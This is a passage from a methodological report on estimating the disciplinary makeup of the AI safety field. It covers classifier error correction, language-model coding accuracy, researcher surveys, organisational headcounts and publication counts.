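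In the agent survey, the two reviewers disagreed on 36 papers, and for 24 of these the choice was between safety and another category. After a week, one reviewer recoded 85 papers, including all those with only medium confidence, and matched the original label on 85.9%. Since the same person changed about one label in seven, the disagreements probably came more from the boundaries between categories than from differences between the two reviewers.

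Coders' training may also affect their labels. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people with backgrounds in engineering, social science and life science coded 911 abstracts for their use of AI methods. Agreement was below 0.6 on a measure similar to kappa, which the study attributes partly to their different backgrounds. If only machine-learning specialists coded AI safety grants, they might agree closely and still miss work that an economist would recognise as economics.

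### How errors change the shares

Even a fairly accurate classifier (a program that assigns labels automatically) can badly misstate a small discipline's share. Suppose 5% of grants go to law, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them but also mislabels 3% of all other grants as law. Correctly labeled law grants then make up 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% of all grants, and grants mislabeled as law make up 0.03 × 95% = 2.85%. The measured share for law is 7.35%, which is 47% higher than the true share.

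The same error rates have different effects on larger disciplines.

| True share | Labelled correctly | Labelled by mistake | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.97% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.85% | 7.35% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% | 20.4% |
| 60% | 54% | 1.2% | 55.2% |

Labeling errors make small disciplines look larger than they are and the largest look smaller. If this happens across all disciplines, the field will appear more diverse than it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that, for rare categories, false positives matter most because even a low error rate applies to the very large number of records outside the category.

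The error can be corrected if its size is known. Let θ be the true share, p the observed share, s the proportion of true cases that the classifier finds, and f the proportion of other cases that it labels by mistake. Then p = sθ + f(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the law example, the corrected share is (7.35 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 4.35 / 87 = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to adjust its results.

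To estimate s and f, somebody has to label a sample by hand and compare those labels with the classifier's. The sample needs to be large. A random sample of 200 grants would contain only about ten law grants and 190 others. If the classifier wrongly labels six of the 190 as law, f is about 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 6.7%. With s fixed at 90%, the corrected share for law could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 6.6%, which is too wide a range to tell whether a funder supports more than a few lawyers.

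One solution is to include extra examples of the rare discipline in the sample to improve the estimate of s, and many more of the other grants to estimate f precisely. The calibration set in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had 70 positive cases and 94 negative ones. The classifier labeled 61 of the positives correctly, so s was 87.1%, and 3 of the negatives incorrectly, so f was 3.2%.

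The correction assumes that these rates hold for every record in the dataset, which may well be false for grants. A classifier that does well on recent awards with long summaries may do worse on old ones with only a title. Dollar shares will be less accurate if errors are more common among large grants, since one wrong label on a $5 million award distorts them more than 50 wrong labels on $20,000 awards. The correction is also unstable when s and f are close, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If s were 60% and f were 40%, dividing by the difference would multiply any error in the observed share by five.

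The same source describes another estimator, PPI++, which starts with a discipline's share of the hand-labelled sample and adds the difference between the classifier's share for the full dataset and its share for the sample. The analyst chooses how much weight to give this difference to reduce random error. For example, if people label 5.5% of a random sample as law and the classifier labels 8% of that sample and 7.35% of the full dataset, the estimate with a weight of 1 is 5.5 + (7.35 − 8) = 4.85%. PPI++ avoids dividing by a small number, but the sample has to represent the full dataset.

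### Language models as coders

Language models can label thousands of grants for little money, and several recent tests have compared their labels with people's. The test closest to the problem here is in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4 to label 8,642 education grants from the US National Science Foundation as theoretical, practical or balanced, based on their titles and abstracts. Two experts then coded 600 of the grants without seeing the model's labels.

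GPT-4 matched the experts' final label on 87% of the 600 grants (kappa 0.80). It was worst at recognising balanced projects, finding 75.9% of them compared with 93.8% of the practical ones. As a result, it labelled 23.5% of the sample balanced, while the experts labelled 27.0% balanced. A language model could easily undercount interdisciplinary AI safety projects for the same reason.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. In the first trial, GPT-4 wrongly labelled 15.8% of proposals as balanced because they contained both theoretical and practical vocabulary. After Gao and colleagues told it to require an explicit link between theory and practice, the share fell to 6.9%. Short abstracts were also harder to label, with 18.6% of those under 100 words needing a second look, compared with 9.4% of longer ones. This is a problem for AI safety grants, since many public records contain only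 a title.

Other tests with academic fields or topics gave broadly similar results.

- In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026), five language models assigned 236 publications to 16 research domains with 72–80% accuracy. A keyword method managed 48%, mainly because it was misled by topics that a paper mentioned only in passing.
- *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 82% in assigning research fields to papers, up to eight points better than older models.
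- Ranka and colleagues labelled 367 Chinese grant abstracts with a method that uses a language model, and matched manual labels more than 75% of the time in four of five topics. It moved 14.3% of theoretical physics grants into materials science, a much larger category.

A 20% error rate is often no higher than the rate at which people disagree with each other. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two human coders agreed on 65.9% of papers when choosing among 22 software-engineering problems. A language model's agreement with the human coders was higher, ranging from 67.0% to 81.8%.

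This does not hold for every task. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compared ratings of how relevant 280 papers were to a review. The two human coders reached a kappa of 0.310, and agreement between people and models was lower, from −0.008 to 0.172. Rating relevance takes more judgment than identifying an academic field, so the result is probably a poor guide to coding degrees. It may be more applicable to deciding whether a grant counts as AI safety.

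A majority vote among several models is not an adequate check, because models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used Claude models released this year to classify instructions for coding agents. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.67–0.80 but with human coders at only 0.46–0.52.

### Which AI safety datasets report their errors?

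Few of the datasets used to describe AI safety come with an error rate. Manifund gave none for Trace's AI-assigned tags, and neither did the analyst who coded Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model to rate its confidence in each label. Such ratings can help pick out papers for human review, but they don't show how often the model is wrong.

ETO discloses more about its classifier for AI safety articles. According to the *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the staff on 75%. ETO doesn't give a kappa, but it would be 0.5 if both groups labelled half of the 256 articles as safety, and 0.33 if both labelled a quarter.

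The trained classifier was correct for 73.1% of the articles it labelled as safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the true safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. At those rates, about 12,000 of them would be mislabelled and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 others, for a true total of around 41,000. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, but they may not in a breakdown by discipline, because the missed articles may come from different fields than the mislabelled ones. The real precision may also be lower, since ETO tested the classifier on articles it had chosen partly for their likely relevance to safety.

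ETO's definition of AI safety probably affects the measured mix of disciplines more than these errors do. ETO normally includes work on robustness, explanation and bias, but it excludes arguments about what AI ethics should contain and says that public policy research is less likely to qualify. For example, it would count a method for making a system follow utilitarian values but not an argument that utilitarianism is the right theory. Even a classifier that applied this definition perfectly would therefore leave out much of what philosophers and political scientists write.

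In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) reports 85% agreement on a screening step for a dataset of conference papers on AI safety and ethics, but a kappa of only 0.46, largely because 77% of the papers passed. Of 1,882 papers that another dataset labels as safety, Silva's dataset gives only 27.3% the same label. The gap probably reflects a difference in definitions rather than careless coding, since Silva reserves the safety label for work on highly capable systems and puts robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate category.

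The error rates for the disciplinary mix are unknown, because all of these checks test whether a paper is about AI safety or which topic it covers, not whether a coder can correctly identify the discipline of a grant or a researcher. Measuring them would not take long. *When AI Meets Science* allowed 40 seconds per abstract, and at that speed two people could each label 600 grants in about seven hours, though records that contain only a title would take longer.

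## What do field surveys and headcounts show?

Surveyors can ask researchers what they studied, which grant records almost never show. But drawing a proper sample requires a list of everyone in the field, and nobody has one for AI safety. For AI as a whole, conference proceedings can serve as the list, and a 2023 survey reached 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. This approach would miss many AI safety researchers, because they post their work on forums or write for governments.

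Attempts to list the people working in AI safety haven't gone well. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used a database called AI Watch to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500, according to McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). A reader who searched AI Watch couldn't find GovAI or several MATS mentors. Surveyors have therefore relied on volunteer respondents, while McAleese has counted staff one organisation at a time.

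### AE Studio's 2024 survey

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, advertised its *Survey for alignment researchers* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people in the field. It promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who took part. One reader asked whether people who had only done an introductory course counted, and AE Studio encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond.

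*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 respondents. Most were under 30, 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 40% had been involved for two years or more. The survey also covered personality, moral values and research priorities, but the published results have no breakdown by academic discipline. AE Studio released the anonymised answers in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so others can at least regroup them by role or experience.

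The survey is more useful on what researchers thought the mix should be. Over 55% agreed to some extent that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm. When readers of a longer write-up, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, asked which disciplines were missing, AE Studio replied that respondents had mentioned cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, ethics, law, sociology and philosophy. One respondent complained that computer scientists dominated the field and knew little about human nature.

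If the 125 respondents were a random sample, the finding that 55% wanted a more multidisciplinary field would have a margin of error of about nine points. But they chose to take part, and the error from that could be much larger. Rocket and colleagues estimated that there were roughly 500 technical researchers around that time. If all 125 respondents were among them, and only 35% of the other 375 wanted a more multidisciplinary field, the true figure would be 40%.

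AE Studio wanted technical researchers, so its survey left out most of the lawyers and political scientists who work on governance. It also probably reached few academics who study the safety of AI systems but don't read LessWrong. Respondents who named their employer came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and PIBBSS weren't among them, though some of their staff may have answered without naming their employer.

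One reader quit the survey partway through because it was long, and predicted that the people who finished it would be junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. These figures reasonably address the concern about seniority, but a sample of funded, experienced researchers can still misrepresent the field's mix of disciplines.

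Another respondent had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp's Slack channel and worried that the donations had attracted the camp's participants. Of the 93 people who chose where their $40 went, 37 picked the camp. AE Studio pointed out that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, and that it had publicly appealed for money. The donations are therefore weak evidence that the camp's participants took the survey in large numbers.

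A sample with more women might well have shown more support for disciplines outside computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering and similar fields. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one in the sample, compared with four to one among MATS's scholars that winter. Berg and colleagues found that women were more likely to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in one of those technical fields.

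### Other surveys, before and since

An earlier analysis pooled several surveys, including one of people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and one by AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field. AI Safety Support ran its survey in early 2021 and asked people to describe their current situation. The analyst used the answers to compare people in industry with people in academia, which groups them by type of employer.

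Even that split depended on the question. The analyst had answers from 89 people in industry and 31 in academia about what would help people, so industry made up 74% of the two groups. On what information people lacked, the numbers were 38 and 27, or 58% industry. People skip questions, and those who answer one may differ from those who answer another. Anyone reporting backgrounds from a survey should use the question about background and say how many people left it blank.

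The AGI Safety Fundamentals data came from 61 people, again recruited partly through LessWrong. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course, and only two planned to seek funding. The analyst reported their next steps but not the fields they came from.

More recent surveys haven't filled the gap. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in the field agreed to publish their answers to a survey conducted before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, but its questions covered the risk of extinction, when advanced AI will arrive and the best use of resources. The sample also depends on whom the organisers invited to the summit. One reader argued that such a survey could easily underrepresent several other intellectual groups in the field, including academic machine-learning researchers.

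### Counting staff by organisation

McAleese's headcounts avoid the problem of volunteers. McAleese lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many full-time equivalents each has, and adds them up. For 2022, McAleese consulted staff pages, asked employees, counted authors of forum posts and publications, and looked at LinkedIn. The update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, and McAleese then checked their websites. The final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess" based on its staff and output.

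McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical in 2025. The technical share therefore fell from about 75% to 55%. The 2022 figures were very uncertain, with a range of 99 to 558 for technical researchers and 41 to 203 for non-technical ones.

This is a change in the type of work, and the change in disciplines could be much smaller. If 80% of technical staff and 20% of non-technical staff trained in computing in both years, computing's share of the whole field would fall from 65% to 53%, a drop of 12 points instead of 20. The share could stay the same if more of the non-technical newcomers were programmers who had moved into policy.

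McAleese also gave each technical organisation a research area. The table adds up the 604 technical FTEs at organisations still active in 2025.

| Research area | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
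| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 2% |
| All other areas | 50 | 8% |

The largest category is a mixture of work that didn't fit elsewhere, and one labeling decision can shift many people between categories. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. Moving them to the miscellaneous category would lower interpretability's share from 20% to 14%.

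The 10 interdisciplinary FTEs belong to PIBBSS and ACS, a research group in Prague, so the 2% figure doesn't measure what share of technical researchers come from outside computer science.

### Staff the headcounts missed

Readers raised many objections to the 2025 count. A technical safety researcher at a university said that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and left out academics who do the same work under another name. McAleese agreed and considered adding an "other" category. Readers also named missing organisations, suggested looking at Chinese research institutes, and asked why the governance list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic. McAleese promised to add more of the missing organisations.

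Another reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 technical researchers in the old post to over 100 in the new one, and suggested that the 2025 count might be too low by 50–100% for the same reason. McAleese replied that the new list had more organisations and that the new model gave each organisation its current size from the year of its founding, which inflates the early years. The technical share in 2025 stays at 55% if both counts are equally low, but rises to 64–71% if only the technical count needs to rise by 50–100%.

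Some of the missing technical staff probably work on safety teams at AI companies. McAleese counted 90 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the companies had 300 technical safety staff, about the capacity of a large airliner, the technical share would be 62%.

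Objections to the 2022 count mostly concerned non-technical staff, whom some readers thought McAleese had overcounted. One reader argued for about 55, partly because few researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology worked on safety. McAleese lowered several estimates and settled on 86. Using 55 instead would make the technical share in 2022 even higher and its later fall larger.

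A large undercount of non-technical staff in 2022 would have the opposite effect. With 277 technical researchers, the field would have needed 229 non-technical staff to match the 2025 mix. McAleese would therefore have had to miss 143 people, which is more than the 86 in the published count and slightly beyond the top of its range. Every 100 technical researchers also missing from the 2022 list would raise the number needed by 83.

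An undercount of that size is plausible. The 2025 non-technical list includes 13 organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, that were founded by 2022 but missing from the 2022 list. Together they had 128 FTEs in 2025. McAleese also seems to have changed the counting rule for some organisations on both lists. In 2022 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed 21 research fellows on its website, and McAleese counted four of them. In 2025 McAleese counted 25 for the centre. One of its researchers commented that perhaps a quarter of those worked on the governance of highly advanced AI, and McAleese accepted that the figure might be too high.

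The next table shows the technical share calculated in several ways that make the two years more comparable. It uses McAleese's unrounded figures, so the published share for 2022 is 76%.

| Version of the counts | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 76% | 55% |
| Using the reader's 55 non-technical staff for 2022 | 83% | 55% |
| Dropping the "other" rows from 2022 | 72% | 55% |
| Dropping advocacy, watchdog and whistleblower groups from 2025 | 76% | 60% |
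| Following only the teams named in 2022 | 72% | 57% |
| Using only the 2025 list, at 2025 sizes | 57% | 55% |

The "other" rows matter because 80 of the 277 technical researchers in 2022 were independents, students and others outside the named organisations, and the 2025 list has no equivalent row. The 2025 list also includes campaign groups such as PauseAI, while the 2022 post was intended to count researchers.

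The fall nearly disappears in the last row, which uses 2025 staff numbers for the organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022, giving 386 technical and 294 non-technical staff. But this hides any real change in the organisations' sizes, for which the row above is better evidence. The technical teams named in 2022 grew only from 197 FTEs to 223, counting those that closed or disappeared from the list as zero, while the non-technical teams grew from 76 to 166. Leaving out Leverhulme, the technical share of these teams still fell from 73% to 61%.

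The technical share therefore probably fell, but by less than the headline figures show. If the 13 missing organisations had half their 2025 staff in 2022, the technical share would have started at 65% and fallen by about ten points. New organisations don't seem to explain the fall, since those founded from 2023 onwards are 55% technical, almost the same as older ones. Most of the real change would have to come from faster growth at existing governance groups such as GovAI, which grew from 10 to 40 FTEs.

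Trainees could now shift the figures more than any of these corrections. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000–2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year, and probably several hundred would finish governance ones. If 2,250 technical and 500 governance fellows each count as a quarter of an FTE, adding them to McAleese's 2025 total would raise the technical share from 55% to 65%.

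### The MATS alumni surveys

A training program has a list of its alumni, so it can at least calculate its survey response rate. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and got 72 responses, a rate of 46%. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. As with its intake reports, MATS didn't publish the degree subjects.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. That is about 28% of the 446 alumni mentioned earlier, though the response rate would be slightly higher if there were fewer alumni when the survey went out. The MATS selection analysis, which used the survey to study alumni careers, warns that the survey was opt-in and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

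Alumni who are doing well in AI safety have more reason to answer a survey from the program that helped them. Someone who went back to biology may ignore the email or no longer use that address. Some people who left the field do reply, such as one respondent in 2024 who was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics. But if alumni from other disciplines leave AI safety more often, the survey will undercount them.

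In an invented example, 357 of 446 alumni trained in machine learning and 89 (20%) in other fields. If 30% of the first group and 18% of the second answer a survey, it gets 107 and 16 responses. People from other fields then make up 13% of the sample, even though everyone who replied told the truth.

The employment results probably contain a coding error, in addition to any bias from who replied. For the 106 respondents the analysis could match to a cohort with application data, its table implies that about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier AI company. Some people on company safety teams may count as both, but the table puts all 18 respondents from the newest group at frontier companies, which is hard to believe. The written takeaways also give a lower range for AI safety organisations, of 50% to over 80%.

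MATS is well placed to correct for non-response because it holds application records for most of its alumni, including those who never answer surveys. It could compare the disciplines of respondents and non-respondents, then give more weight to respondents from fields with low response rates. In the example, each machine-learning respondent would count as 3.3 people and each of the others as 5.6, which restores the true 20%. The weights would help less with questions about careers, because biologists who stayed in AI safety and answered the survey poorly represent those who left.

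## What do counts of published papers add?

Many of the academics missing from McAleese's headcount publish papers, so they can be found through those papers even if they have never had a grant or fellowship in AI safety. Papers also list their authors, which many grant records don't, and some list a funder or training program in the acknowledgments, so a reader can connect a grant with the people who did the work.

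### The AI Safety Research Tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the method behind the AI Safety Research Tracker, a 2026 project supported by a BlueDot rapid grant. The tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Each safety paper was then assigned to one of 17 research areas and scored on a seven-point rubric for how central safety was to it.

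| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| Total | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

The post gives no error rate for the model's labels, so readers can't correct the shares for misclassification. But the model labeled only 0.3% of 2019 papers as safety work, so it can't have wrongly given that label to more than about 0.3% of that year's other papers. At that rate, no more than 40 of the 999 papers labeled as safety work in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen since 2019, because far more papers now deal with language models and could be mistaken for safety work, but it would have to be many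 times higher to explain the growth in safety papers.

Silva found almost the same trend in a separate count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with a rise from 0.7% to 6.1% in the tracker. About three-fifths of Silva's papers come from the tracker's three conferences, and both projects count only work on frontier or highly capable systems as safety. Their agreement is reassuring about the labelling, but it doesn't show that this definition is the right one.

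The tracker's breakdown by research area mostly describes recent work, since three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

| Research area | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
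| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Nine other areas | 214 | 9.2% |

With all 17 areas counted separately, the effective number is 6.1, compared with 5.6 for PIBBSS's first cohort. But the tracker's figure measures the mix of research areas, and computer scientists could have written nearly all of these papers. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the three machine-learning conferences had a wider mix of disciplines than a fellowship of philosophers, physicists and biologists.

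### What machine-learning conferences leave out

The 26 policy papers are poor evidence of how much governance research exists. Lawyers mostly publish in law reviews and political scientists in politics journals, and both write reports for think tanks. None of this work can appear in the tracker, so governance research could double without changing the tracker's figure. A lawyer who did submit a paper to ICML would probably face reviewers from machine learning, and the conference rejects at least 70% of submissions.

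Silva's count shows how large this venue bias can be. Three conferences on AI ethics and society published only 2.5% of the papers in the count but 55% of the 254 that focused on race, so leaving them out would have removed more than half of the research on race. About 140 of their 1,708 papers (8.2%) focused on race, compared with about 0.17% of papers at the seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Papers by economists or philosophers on AI safety may be just as concentrated in venues the tracker doesn't cover.

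Paper counts can miss technical work in the same way. The tracker has only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Its creators acknowledge that much safety research appears only in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. A comparison of papers with funding, like the one that made interpretability look underfunded, therefore depends partly on where each area's researchers like to publish.

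Silva also recorded the evidence each paper used, which is somewhat more closely related to discipline than the paper's topic is. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. A sociologist's paper based on interviews with users of AI systems would probably be among the other 6%, so the 94% figure suggests that social science methods are rare in safety papers at these conferences. The figure is less informative about physicists or philosophers, who could run the same automated tests as other researchers.

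### Who paid for the papers?

The tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programs and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers, or 26%, had a confirmed link.

Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but the totals imply that about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link, so the share roughly halved in 2026. The creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations with organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The share fell because other researchers' output grew faster, even though the number of linked papers also grew a great deal.

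Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only the first part of the acknowledgements. Researchers whose employer has a general-support grant may also not think to thank the funder in every paper.

The ranking of organisations depends heavily on how the creators assigned credit. If each paper is counted for the organisation that led the work, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If papers are counted by any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Under the first method, a fellowship got credit even if only the acknowledgements mentioned it, while a company got credit only if its own staff led the paper. A paper that a university student wrote during a MATS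 fellowship would therefore count for MATS, even if it had a co-author at DeepMind.

A study of only the tracked organisations' grants and fellowships would miss about three-quarters of the safety papers at these conferences, and five-sixths of those in 2026. The researchers it missed may still have funding, such as university salaries or government grants. Most of them probably work in computer science, so leaving them out would make the field look less dominated by machine learning than it is. For example, if machine-learning specialists wrote 60% of the papers linked to the tracked organisations and 95% of the others, their share of all the papers would be 86%.

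However, some funders would not count all of these papers as part of the field. The tracker doesn't measure how much a paper might reduce catastrophic risks, because its creators found that language models judged this badly. Another 2026 project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, collected nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator thought that most of them were not substantive and that academics had written them mainly to advance their careers. A funder who agrees might care only about the 600 linked papers and a small part of the rest. A count of papers can't settle this disagreement about their value, but a funder who excludes the other papers should say so before describing the field's disciplinary mix.

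That database also has gaps. Its creator began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Claude confidently classified as safety research. A philosopher's paper that cited only one of the starting papers would be left out. When a reader suggested adding Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research, the creator replied that the database seemed to have nothing from it, so the method could miss even work central to the field.

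### The Emerging Technology Observatory's wider count

ETO's count is far larger than the tracker's, which has 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from the same years with at least one US author and gives their share of the world total as 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000.

Most of this gap comes from the number of articles searched. ETO's figures for all AI research imply about 1.8 million English-language articles, compared with 31,566 at the tracker's three conferences. Safety makes up about 3% of ETO's articles and 1.9% of the tracker's, so the shares differ much less than the totals. ETO's wider definition of safety research probably explains some of the remaining difference. It covers work on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real conditions, including user training and the design of human-computer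 interaction as well as robustness and bias.

The prominent topics and institutions are different too. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters of articles. Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have the most articles in the latest data, and the German engineering company Robert Bosch is among the top ten companies. Few of the researchers who wrote these articles would appear in a database of philanthropic grants or a list of MATS alumni.

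A wider definition doesn't necessarily bring in more disciplines. ETO excludes studies of indirect effects, such as how widespread AI might destabilise some governments, and political scientists would be more likely to write those. CSET, the Georgetown centre that helps maintain ETO's data, used a still narrower definition in an earlier brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which limited the term mainly to technical research and left out legal, political and social work. Under that definition, the measured share of lawyers would be close to zero however many worked on AI.

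ETO's three editions also don't form a reliable series.

| Years covered | Safety articles | US share | Articles with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

Between the last two editions of its Research Almanac, ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024. US output was growing, so the number of US articles should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields, which probably explain the drop. Anyone comparing the two editions would mistake at least part of this revision for a real decline in American research.

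ETO could in principle report safety articles by discipline, because it scores every article against 19 broad disciplines by comparing the text with Wikipedia articles on each discipline. But these scores describe an article's subject, so they can't show its authors' backgrounds.

### Comparing ethics and safety papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. These totals don't show the relative sizes of the two fields, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the two sets differently. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, up to July 2025. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and various individual researchers.

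This method finds work that the tracker can't. The 35 organisations include GovAI, the policy institute RAND and the Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists worked. But the disciplinary mix depends on which organisations are listed, so adding one more philosophy institute would raise philosophy's share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their selection may be biased and that the ethics side leaves out work on law, governance and philosophy published elsewhere.

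AI safety and AI ethics papers shared several concerns, including interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The clearest difference in methods was that ethics researchers often involved the people affected by AI systems in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did. The wording of safety papers has also become more similar to that of ethics papers. This could mean that safety researchers are taking up ideas from other disciplines, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making all scientific prose more alike.

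The 383 papers came from the pair's own *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). To try to avoid the bias towards computer science, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover many disciplines. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from influential work, and kept 383 after screening. The largest of four clusters of terms in these papers concerned people, health and society, but the other three concerned reinforcement learning, supervised learning and adversarial attacks.

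Their search terms may have reduced the benefit of using broader databases. To match, a paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain an AI term and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A law article about liability for accidents caused by AI could easily contain none of these words. They also excluded papers specific to one application, which would remove much of what doctors write about the safety of medical AI.

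### From papers to authors' disciplines

None of these counts records what the authors trained in, but publication histories can provide a rough substitute. Markus and colleagues sorted each author's earlier papers into three broad groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90% of their papers in one group got that label, and everyone else got two labels.

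The same method would work for the tracker's 2,328 papers. It could also fill a gap in the grant databases, because Open Philanthropy's money helped to support the people who wrote the 120 papers crediting it, and some of them don't appear in any grant record. The results would over-represent grants that lead to conference papers, and might leave out a grant for policy advice.

Labels based on publications also change as people move between fields. A physicist with 20 physics papers would still count only as a natural scientist after two safety papers, but a third would reduce physics to 87% of their papers and add a computer-science label. Many new fellows have published nothing and would have no label. The three groups are also too broad for some purposes, such as separating physicists from biologists.

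Some studies also remove people who publish only once. Roytburg and Miller did this to make their network of co-authors easier to analyse, and kept only 22% of the authors. This is reasonable for studying who works with whom, but it removes outsiders that a study of disciplines needs to find, such as a law professor who contributes to a single safety paper.

Studies based on arXiv, the preprint server that Markus and colleagues used, also depend on the server's submission rules. For example, a monthly limit on submissions per person would mostly affect people who publish often. If more of them were machine-learning researchers than philosophers or lawyers, the share of papers by teams of only computer scientists could fall even if those teams wrote as much as before. The tracker's main figures come from conference proceedings, so such a limit wouldn't affect them directly.

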